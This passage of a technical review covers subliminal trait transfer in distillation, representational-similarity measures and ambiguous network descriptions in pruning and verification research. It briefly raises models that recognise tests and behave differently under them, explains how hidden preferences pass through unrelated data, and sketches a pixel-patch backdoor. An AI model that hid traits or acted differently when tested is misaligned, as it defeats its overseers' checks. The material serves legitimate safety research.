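Zhang and Chen attribute this to how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights shows up in the logits that the student copies. They estimate the share at about 11 per cent for the narrow fully connected network and close to zero for the convolutional ones. When the student copies spare logits on noise, the share is close to 100 per cent. The original digit experiment is therefore an unusually favourable case, and its success doesn't imply that a hidden trait will pass through a network's ordinary outputs.

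### The steering-vector explanation in language models

Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism in language models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, with about seven billion parameters. They propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They computed the teacher's vector by taking the model's average activations under instructions to love cats and subtracting its average activations under neutral instructions. To find the student's, they compared its activations before and after fine-tuning.

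The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference more often. Undoing the change along this vector in the student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the behaviour. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that never made the original model name the animal, and the student acquired none of those four preferences.

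In a fully connected network, adding a fixed vector to a layer's summed inputs is the same as changing its biases. Blank and colleagues therefore repeated the digit experiment but trained only the student's biases. Accuracy stayed near 10 per cent. They concluded that steering vectors explain subliminal learning in language models but not in the digit network, and left explaining the digit result to future work.

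The failure may come from the trait rather than the type of network. A preference for cats can be a constant push in one direction for every question. Recognising digits requires different responses to different images, which a constant push is much less able to produce. A useful control would be to train only the biases on the digit labels, to find out how accurate the network can become when only its biases change.

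There is also evidence that language models can transfer more than a fixed vector. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the trait is an arbitrary function, defined by a small network with random weights. The student copied the teacher's filtered next-token probabilities. For one of three such functions, the student's answers on new inputs beat a linear fit by 0.11 in R², the share of variation explained. The amount of nonlinear transfer differed between the functions. A language model is unlikely to contain such a function already, so adding a fixed vector probably could not activate it.

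Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute the steering-vector account even for animal preferences. They used two other models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a steering vector, the student's activations shifted along the same vector, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. The student also acquired the preference when they used written instructions instead, but without any such shift. Training only a steering vector on the instructed teachers' data failed to transfer the preference.

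Part of the conflict may come from the methods. Hadley and Gultepe took their vectors from questions about each animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instructions that created the preference, so the two groups were looking for different directions. That difference can't explain why a freshly trained vector failed, but Hadley and Gultepe trained it at only one layer of each model.

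Hadley and Gultepe's own explanation is closer to the digit experiment. They think the animal and the numbers are linked by accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student share. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the link depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, noise should have weakened it. They tried only one form of the test and do not claim it proves that accidental connections cause transfer in the unmodified models.

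### Different training conditions

The digit effect occurs when training changes all the weights with plain gradient descent. According to Blank and colleagues, the original study found it even after a single step. In three language models, they found transfer only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The number of columns in the first thin matrix, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

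Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, which has no equivalent in the digit network. In one test, students named wolves in about 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in their fine-tuning, and in 13 per cent with an empty one.

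Later work shows that the difference between the two settings is at least partly one of degree. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, from teachers with a steering vector. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer no longer peaked at intermediate ranks but fell as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3 per cent. But transfer grew with the number of different examples, and with enough of them, plain gradient descent worked as well. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2.

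### One effect or two

The steering vector and the one-step argument can both be correct, since the first describes what the student has learned by the end of training and the second explains why training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The one-step argument applies to any network that learns by gradient descent from the same starting point as its teacher. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on the teacher's numbers had a weak but consistent component along the teacher's vector, a pattern similar to the one Kitkana and Arora found. The same process could produce a constant steering vector in one student and a set of digit detectors in another, because their teachers had learned different things.

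The need for a shared starting point carried over from the digit network to language models. A Qwen student with seven billion parameters named cats 2 per cent of the time before training on numbers from a teacher of the same size, and 68 per cent of the time afterwards. Students of four other sizes from the same family changed by less than four percentage points. However, Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

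A fairer comparison of mechanisms would give both kinds of network the same kind of trait. *Beyond Owls* does this by giving language models a function to learn. Conversely, one could train a digit teacher to favour the answer 7 whatever the image, and test whether a student that can change only its biases also learns to favour 7. If it did, the failed bias test would reflect the difficulty of digit recognition rather than a separate mechanism.

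Results on defences have not carried over reliably between language models and the digit network. Liminal training adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then fades out. Its inventors reported that it suppressed transfer in small language models. When Kitkana and Arora applied it to the digit network, average accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 per cent, because the student caught up as the penalty faded. Feng and colleagues tested a different penalty on language models, which limits changes to the weights, and found that it strengthened the transfer.

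## Small convolutional networks and whether equal behaviour means equal representations

In the digit experiment on subliminal learning, a student acquired its teacher's skill only if both networks had started from the same weights. But starting from the same weights doesn't ensure that two networks learn the same internal representations. In 2026 Ertuğrul Mutlu trained pairs of small convolutional networks from identical weights on the same digits in different orders. Their accuracies became almost equal, but their hidden layers stayed measurably different. In another study that year, researchers deliberately reorganised the hidden neurons of a small network, and the standard measures of similarity hardly changed.

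Whether equal behaviour means equal representations matters for safety because developers judge models mostly by their behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model can recognise a test, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish its actual alignment. If equal behaviour implied equal representations, researchers could apply an explanation of one network to every other network that passes the same tests. Otherwise they have to examine each network separately.

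According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations that preserve the same usable information about the input support the same tasks equally well. But two networks can perform equally well on a task without preserving the same information, because a task usually needs only part of it and the networks can discard different parts of the rest.

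### Measures of similarity

To compare two hidden layers, researchers give both networks the same images. Similar neurons may come in a different order in each network, so most measures compare how the two layers arrange the images:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of images in each layer and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.
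- Procrustes analysis rotates one layer's set of points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch.
- Mutual nearest neighbours takes the k images closest to a given image in each layer and counts how many appear in both lists. If the three closest images are 4, 7 and 9 in one layer and 4, 9 and 12 in the other, the score is 2/3.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the activations in the two layers vary together.

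For CKA, let X and Y contain the activations of the two layers, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation, a reflection or an overall change of scale.

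Suppose three networks with two hidden neurons each have to tell 3s from 8s:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Thick 3 | 1, −1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Thin 8 | −1, 1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Thick 8 | −1, −1 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 |

For networks 1 and 2, XᵀY has 8 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 64 + 16 = 80. The denominator is √32 × √272 ≈ 93.3, which gives a CKA of 0.86. For networks 1 and 3, CKA is 16/(√32 × 4) ≈ 0.71. All three networks can separate the digits perfectly. Network 2 contains the same information as network 1, and halving one output weight would make their outputs identical. Network 3 has lost the thickness of the line. A CKA below 1 can therefore reflect missing information or just a different scaling.

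### Learning the digits in a different order

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) used a network with two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by 128 hidden neurons and ten logits. With padding that preserves the image size in each convolution, the network has 421,642 parameters.

One copy of the network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for another ten. The second copy started from the same weights and trained on the two groups in the reverse order. Networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when they train on something new, so a comparison at this point would mostly show which digits came last. Mutlu therefore added a common phase in which both copies trained on 5,000 images of every digit, in the same batches and the same order. This phase lasted 10,000 steps, about twice as many as the two earlier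 phases combined.

Mutlu trained 20 such pairs with different seeds. Sixteen counted as matched, meaning that both copies reached 97 per cent accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The difference score is 1 minus the CKA between the two copies, averaged over the second convolutional layer and the 128-neuron layer and measured on 2,000 test images. Mutlu reports only this combined score, so it is unclear which layer differs more.

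| Stage | Pairs | Accuracy of the two copies | Difference score | Images with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When first matched | 16 | Within 0.2 points | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| After 10,000 common steps | 20 | 98.60% and 98.48% | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| After 50,000 common steps | 5 | 98.48% and 98.32% | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Rotated digits, after 10,000 common steps | 5 | 98.73% and 98.69% | 0.165 | 2.4% |

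A score of 0.14 roughly equals the difference between networks 1 and 2 in the example above. The score showed no sign of shrinking over 50,000 common steps, more than ten times the length of the earlier phases. It rose in four of the five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish that the difference keeps growing.

The last row comes from a control experiment. In the main design, the two early phases differed in labels as well as images. In the control, both phases included all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. The difference was about as large as in the main design, so it doesn't depend on learning the labels in separate groups.

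The copies had nearly equal accuracy, but they didn't behave identically. After 10,000 shared steps, each got about 1.5 per cent of the digits wrong, so they could disagree on at most 2.9 per cent, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent. If both figures refer to the same test images, the copies hardly ever made the same mistake. The experiment is good evidence that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal representations, but weaker evidence about networks that agree on every image.

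It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the order of the digit groups. Mutlu did not compare two copies that learned the groups in the same order but received the images in different batches. Such copies might also differ, since Frankle and his co-authors found in their lottery ticket research that the order of the data alone could lead two copies of a larger network to different solutions. The score therefore shows that the copies diverged and stayed apart, but not that their hidden layers retain information about which digits came first.

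To test whether either copy had lost information about the digits, Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the 128 hidden activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers for the two copies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples, the classifiers for the copies that had started with the digits 0 to 4 did 0.58 points better. Both copies thus contained nearly the same information about the labels, although it may have been slightly easier to extract from one of them.

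The activation function may help preserve the difference. A ReLU neuron whose summed input is negative for every image has a gradient of zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. After 50,000 common steps, the average difference was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU at the same learning rate. It was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but not statistically significant by the usual tests.

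### Why training need not remove the difference

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom the hidden layer has in a linear network with two weight matrices, which computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the outputs the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. This gave them enough freedom to choose weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

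Some additional requirements remove this freedom. If the weights also have the smallest possible sum of squares, the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer are fixed, and the hidden representation can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The same holds if the network has to tolerate noise in its weights. Tolerating noise in the inputs or generalising well is not enough to fix these similarities.

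Mutlu trained without weight decay, which favours small weights. In a linear network, the loss would have given the two copies no reason to converge on the same representation once both had solved the task. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would show whether its absence also explains the difference between the copies in a nonlinear network.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares nonlinear networks that draw the same picture of a skull by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. One network represents the skull's left-right symmetry internally, while networks that learn the picture by ordinary gradient descent usually represent the two sides separately. The paper raises the possibility that large models contain this kind of duplication, but does not demonstrate it.

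### Rearranging 800 neurons

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of analysing a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron. Comparing the rows shows which images produce similar activations in a layer, and so what information a later layer could extract from it. Two networks have decoding alignment if these similarities between images match. Comparing the columns shows which neurons respond alike, and whether they form separate groups or blend into one another. Networks have encoding alignment if their neurons are organised in the same way.

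RSA, CKA and Procrustes analysis all compare rows, so rotating a layer's activations doesn't change their scores, even though each neuron then responds to a different mixture of features. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work established this limitation. Their experiment tests whether training can substantially change how the neurons are organised while these scores stay high.

Bertram and colleagues' network has 16 filters in the first convolutional layer and 32 in the second. The second layer's output covers 5 × 5 positions, which gives 32 × 25 = 800 values that feed directly into the ten logits. They treat these values as a population of 800 neurons. The whole network has 12,810 parameters.

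They labelled each neuron with its preferred digit, the one that activates it most on average, and added a second term to the loss:

L = L_digits + λ L_cluster

For a neuron i and another neuron p with the same preferred digit, L_cluster contains

−log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ)]

where zᵢ lists neuron i's activations over a batch of images, scaled to length 1, and τ is 0.07. The term is small when neuron i responds much like neuron p and unlike the other neurons. Raising λ therefore sorts the neurons into specialists for particular digits.

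To measure encoding alignment, Bertram and colleagues represent each network's neurons as a set of points, with neurons that respond similarly close together. They then look for the matching between the two networks' points that best preserves the distances within each set. This gives the Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, which is 1 if the sets have the same shape.

| λ | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Gromov–Wasserstein similarity |
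|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.284 |

The main comparison used 20 seeds with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 10. The average CKA with the baseline was 0.976 in both groups, so clustering affected it no more than a change of seed did. But the Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell from 0.958 to 0.502. At λ = 50, RSA and CKA also fell noticeably, so they are not completely insensitive to the reorganisation.

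The clustered networks also used their neurons somewhat differently. Bertram and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to each logit by multiplying the neuron's activation by the size of the logit's gradient with respect to that activation. The average overlap between the contributions for different digits was 0.41 in the clustered networks and 0.46 in the ordinary ones, a small but statistically clear difference. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks had a mean accuracy of 28 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the ordinary networks. The evidence for this difference in behaviour is weaker, because the gap was not significant at any single level of blur.

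The clustering loss changes several things at once, including how sharply neurons prefer one digit and how they connect, so the experiment can't show that the grouping itself causes the other differences. Bertram and colleagues also haven't yet checked the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against networks whose circuits are known to differ.

### Comparing networks with brains

Neuroscientists use RSA and CKA to judge how well an artificial network models part of the brain. A high score shows that the network and the brain region distinguish stimuli in a similar way, but not that they have similar kinds of neurons. Neurons in the mouse retina fall into known types with distinct responses, whereas those in the primary visual cortex form a continuum. A model could match the cortex on CKA even if its neurons fell into separate specialized groups.

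In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons nearly reproduced the full population's scores. They also compared two ways of picking about 100 neurons, spread across the whole range of response types or concentrated in ten tight groups. For the retina, CKA with the full population was 0.97 for the spread-out sample and 0.98 for the concentrated one. RSA and CKA also stayed high for both kinds of sample in a vision transformer, a large image model.

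These tests are less direct than the digit experiment. They compare part of a system with the whole system, so they show that the scores can miss differences between groups of neurons, but not how often two separately trained large models, or a model and a brain, differ in this way.

### What the small size made possible

Larger convolutional networks often contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations and in many designs store running averages from the training data. Mutlu's network has none, so any trace of earlier training had to be in its ordinary weights and biases. Training also took little enough compute that Mutlu could run 20 pairs, continue five of them for 50,000 steps, and then repeat the long runs with another activation function.

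The clustering loss compares every neuron with every other one at each training step, which means about 640,000 comparisons for 800 neurons. Bertram and colleagues count 151,296 units in a single layer of the vision transformer. Comparing them all would take about 23 billion comparisons, and they analysed a sample of 2,000 units instead.

With a small network, researchers can also inspect the images behind a difference in scores. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a convolutional network on only the digits 3, 5 and 8 and compared an early version with 94 per cent accuracy to a later one with 98 per cent. Their method searched for and found groups of images that lie close together in one version's representation but not in the other's. A common method that explains each version separately picked almost the same images for both.

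### Evidence from larger networks

Studies of larger networks agree that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. They are divided on whether the differences shrink as networks grow.

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) is the closest counterpart to Mutlu's experiment. It fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, each containing facts about different people under invented names. A linear probe on the activations could then distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for names not used to train the probe. After the model was trained for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, probe accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

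This is stronger evidence than Mutlu's that training order leaves a record, because the probe recovers the order itself. In a control that mixed the datasets from the start, the probe did no better than chance. The trace weakened during common training, unlike the difference in the digit networks, but it mostly levelled off after the first few epochs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it survives because gradient descent puts no pressure on the network to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

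Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared pairs of VGG or ResNet image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They looked for groups of neurons in the two networks whose activations could be reconstructed from each other by linear formulas. In most convolutional layers they found very little overlap, and in deep networks almost none. They left open whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was unsuitable.

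*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for a broad class of models that includes language models and ordinary classifiers, two models with exactly equal output probabilities have final representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, under a mild condition, but that almost equal probabilities do not guarantee this. For example, two classifiers that both give nearly all the probability to the correct label have almost the same outputs, even if their representations arrange the classes in completely different ways. The paper found such differences between CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar performance. On artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations.

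*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also found that size mattered, though it compared the models' predictions, not their hidden layers. During training, predictions from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Differences between small networks may therefore overstate those between large ones.

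In 2024 Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed a much broader form of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a common one, even if some models learn from images and others from text. Much of the later dispute is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA tends to rise with the number of neurons per test image, even for unrelated representations. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score further. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which image belonged to which activations and recalculating the scores. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

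The first of these problems could also affect the experiment with 800 neurons, which used only 500 test images. It matters less for Mutlu's experiment, which used at most 128 neurons per layer and 2,000 images.

The agreement on neighbours may be only coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that an image model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories and organise the details differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer when there are more images to choose from.

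Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, training made the models less alike, as measured by CKA. The average CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained models.

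## When the reported architecture does not determine the network

A description of a network can sound complete and still fit several networks. For example, a digit classifier might have two convolutional layers of 3-by-3 filters, 32 in the first and 64 in the second, each followed by 2-by-2 pooling, then 128 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping one value, usually the largest, from each block of four. On MNIST, this description fits a network with 421,642 parameters if the convolutional layers pad the edges of their inputs, and one with 225,034 if they don't. Mutlu's network for comparing training orders has these layers, so its size also depends on padding.

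The detail is padding, a border of zeros that lets a filter be centred on the pixels at the edge of an image. A filter k pixels wide, moving s pixels at a time across i pixels with p zeros added at each end, fits in

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1

positions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With i = 28, k = 3 and s = 1, a border of one zero gives 28 positions, and no border gives 26.

| Layer | Output with padding | Parameters | Output without padding | Parameters |
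|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 filters | 28 × 28 × 32 | 320 | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 |
| Pooling | 14 × 14 × 32 | 0 | 13 × 13 × 32 | 0 |
| 64 filters | 14 × 14 × 64 | 18,496 | 11 × 11 × 64 | 18,496 |
| Pooling | 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 | 0 | 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 | 0 |
| Hidden layer | 128 | 401,536 | 128 | 204,928 |
| Output layer | 10 | 1,290 | 10 | 1,290 |
| Whole network | | 421,642 | | 225,034 |

The filters have the same number of parameters in both networks. The difference in parameter count comes entirely from the hidden layer, where each of the 128 neurons has one weight for every value the second pooling step outputs.

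The two networks also use different parts of the image. Without padding, the second pooling step receives 11 rows and 11 columns, which it pools in blocks of two, dropping the last row and column. As a result, the bottom two rows and the two right-hand columns of the image have no effect on the output. MNIST digits rarely reach the edge, so this would hardly reduce accuracy. But it would matter if a researcher tried to train in a backdoor that makes the network misbehave whenever a patch of 2 by 2 pixels appears in the bottom right corner. The padded network could learn this backdoor, but the unpadded one could not, because the patch has no effect on its output.

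Reporting the parameter count would rule out many readings, but sometimes more than one would remain. The network has 315,146 parameters if only the first convolution has padding, if only the second does, or if neither does and pooling rounds its output size up instead of down, which some software allows. A count of 421,642 also fits a second network, with padding only in the second convolution and pooling that rounds up.

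Other choices don't affect the parameter count. Activation functions have no parameters, but replacing tanh with ReLU removed most of the compression in the information bottleneck experiments.

### The audit of 81 pruning papers

The fullest audit of this problem comes from research on pruning, the deletion of weights from a network. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected results from 81 papers, all but two published since 2010, to learn which pruning method works best. They concluded that they could not tell from the literature.

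One reason was that the papers rarely tested the same combination of architecture and dataset. They used 132 architectures and 49 datasets in 195 combinations, and the most common appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier one. Blalock and colleagues also found that the same name often referred to different networks in different papers, and that it was sometimes impossible to tell which network a paper had used.

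The worst confusion was over VGG, a family of convolutional image classifiers. Many papers used "VGG-16" or just "VGG" for different networks, as if there were one standard version. Some left out the fully connected layers at the end, some made them smaller, and others added normalisation or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

Two networks called VGG-16 can differ greatly in size. The original VGG-16 for ImageNet has about 138 million parameters, about 124 million of them in its three fully connected layers. If a paper reports deleting 90 per cent of the weights, about 14 million remain in the original but only 1.5 million in a version without those layers. The second result is much more impressive, because the fully connected layers contain many weights that the network doesn't need.

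The lottery ticket experiments also used an adapted VGG. Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19 had 20 million weights, while the original VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters. The network they first called ResNet-18 was about a fortieth the size of the usual ResNet-18, which has more than 11 million parameters.

Even a correct layer count does not fully identify a ResNet, because two papers from 2016 introduced two versions of the design and "ResNet-50" could refer to either. A few authors specified which they used, but so few papers mentioned the ambiguity that Blalock and colleagues doubted whether everyone knew about it.

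Some descriptions could not be traced to a specific network. One paper credited its "VGGNet" to a source that describes three VGG networks. Another used a "VGG-S" from a public collection that no longer contained a model of that name. Frankle and Carbin's paper and one by Zhuang Liu and colleagues each referred to the other for details, and after both groups revised their papers at the same time, readers could no longer resolve the references. The audit, which Frankle co-wrote, includes his own work among these bad examples.

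The measurements were also inconsistent. Suppose pruning reduces a network from 100 weights to 20. The usual compression ratio is 100/20 = 5, but many pruning papers used the same term for 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. "Pruned%" could mean the share of weights removed or the share left. Three papers reported 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion operations for the same image classifier, AlexNet, on the same dataset. Counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations instead of one would explain a factor of two, but the highest count is about four times the lowest.

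Blalock and colleagues give examples of unclear architectures but don't count how many of the 81 papers had this problem. Their total of 132 architectures is also somewhat inexact, because it depends on deciding when two names refer to the same network. In their plots, they merged AlexNet with a slightly modified version called CaffeNet because authors often confused the two. The audit is good evidence that unclear descriptions were common enough to obstruct comparisons, but it doesn't provide a rate that applies to other fields or later papers.

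### Three networks called LeNet-5

The name LeNet-5 is especially a problem for research on small networks. In the audit, 11 papers used "LeNet-5" on MNIST and 14 used "LeNet-5-Caffe", a version distributed with the Caffe software library. Another 12 used LeNet-300-100, which has no convolutional layers.

| | Original, 1998 | Common modern rebuild | Caffe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, all 5 by 5 | 6 and 16 | 6 and 16 | 20 and 50 |
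| Values after the second pooling step | 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 | 400 | 50 × 4 × 4 = 800 |
| Hidden neurons | 120 and 84 | 120 and 84 | 500 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 61,706 | 431,080 |

The original and the modern rebuilds differ only slightly in size, but how they differ varies by layer. In the original, most of the 16 filters in the second convolutional layer are connected to only some of the six outputs of the first, the pooling steps have trainable weights, and the output layer compares its input with fixed patterns. Modern rebuilds usually connect every filter to all six outputs, use pooling without weights and end in an ordinary output layer. The Caffe version has seven times as many parameters, about 93 per cent of which are on the connections into its single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

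Even a detailed description of a network can be wrong. Blalock and colleagues praise a 2017 paper for stating both that it used LeNet-5-Caffe and exactly which layers the network had, but the paper lists a fully connected layer of 800 units that does not exist in the Caffe files. The number probably comes from the 800 values that the second pooling step passes to the hidden layer. Pruning researchers have a reason to list these values, because a method that removes whole neurons can also remove some of these inputs. Someone who took the description literally and added a layer of 800 neurons before the layer of 500 would add 640,800 parameters, for a total of 1,071,880, about two and a half times the real number.

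The LeNet version also matters for interpretability. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) explains a "LeNet5" trained on MNIST by replacing its last layers with a decision tree. The tree takes the activations of an internal layer as input and is trained to reproduce the network's predictions, using only a few activations at each branch. It shows which neurons the network relies on for each digit, and blocking selected neurons can force the network to predict a chosen digit. A tree placed after the convolutional layers would have 400 input activations in the original LeNet-5 and 800 in the Caffe version. Claims that a few neurons determine the prediction are therefore hard to compare between studies unless both report which LeNet they used.

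### Why 5×100 and 6×100 can be the same network

Current safety research has the same problem with names. Robustness verification tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's classification. There are too many possible changes to test each one, so a verifier calculates bounds that hold for all of them. If x₁ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, the output of a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) must be between 0.2 and 0.6. The verifier carries these bounds through every layer, and the proof succeeds if the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class. More precise methods also track how the neurons depend on one another.

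*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on 44 networks, including two fully connected MNIST networks named 5×100 and 6×100. The names suggest five and six layers of 100 neurons, but the paper lists 510 neurons for both. It lists 610 for a CIFAR-10 network also named 6×100.

Many of the networks come from *ERAN*, a verification tool from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which also reports how many layers of activation functions each network has. The neuron counts include only neurons with an activation function, and together the two numbers suggest what the names mean:

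| Dataset and name | Neurons | Activation layers | Layers that fit both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 510 | 6 | 5 of 100 neurons, 1 of 10 |
| MNIST 6×100 | 510 | 6 | 5 of 100 neurons, 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | 610 | 7 | 6 of 100 neurons, 1 of 10 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 6 | 6 of 500 neurons |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 3,072 | 3 | 3 of 1,024 neurons |

In the first three networks, the ten output neurons seem to have a ReLU and so are included in the count. The first number in the name includes the output layer for MNIST 6×100, but not for MNIST 5×100 or CIFAR-10 6×100. In the last two networks, the output neurons have no activation function and are not included in the count. The first number still seems to include the output layer for 4×1024, but it does not for 6×500. So the first number can mean either the number of hidden layers or the total number of layers, even for networks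 trained on the same dataset.

If this reading is right, MNIST 5×100 and 6×100 have the same architecture, 784-100-100-100-100-100-10, with 119,910 parameters. The running times reported by Singh and colleagues support this reading. With one of the more precise methods, their system took 0.0518 milliseconds per image for 5×100, 0.0525 for 6×100, and 0.0843 for 9×100, which does have more layers. Three other systems also took almost the same time on 5×100 as on 6×100.

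According to SRI Lab, ETH Zurich, the network named 5×100 was trained with DiffAI, a defence against small changes to the input, and the other was trained without such a defence. Someone who compared the two to find out how an extra layer affects robustness would therefore be measuring the effect of the defence. Singh and colleagues also tested the networks with different amounts of change, up to 0.04 per pixel for the defended network and 0.004 for the other.

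A ReLU on the outputs can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the logit for the correct class is −0.2 and the highest other logit is −1.5. The correct class has the highest output, but adding a final ReLU would set every output to zero, and the classes would tie. A proof that the correct class has the highest logit therefore carries over to the network with a final ReLU only if that logit is also shown to be positive.

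Readers can also use neuron counts to recover details that a network's name leaves out. The small convolutional networks in the collection are ConvSmall and ConvMed. ConvSmall has 3,604 neurons on MNIST and 4,852 on CIFAR-10, whose images are slightly larger. ConvMed has 5,704 on MNIST and 7,144 on CIFAR-10. All four counts fit two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters of 4 by 4 pixels and a stride of 2. The ConvSmall counts fit only without padding and with 100 more hidden neurons, and the ConvMed counts fit only with padding and 1,000 more hidden neurons. For ConvSmall on MNIST, the calculation is 13 × 13 × 16 + 5 × 5 × 32 + 100 = 3,604.

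The same arithmetic shows that the VGG-16 in the list has the large fully connected layers that some of the pruning papers had removed. It has 13,555,712 neurons, counting every position of every filter as one. The original's 13 convolutional layers account for 13,547,520 of them, and its two fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 account for the other 8,192. The count can't show whether anyone added normalisation.

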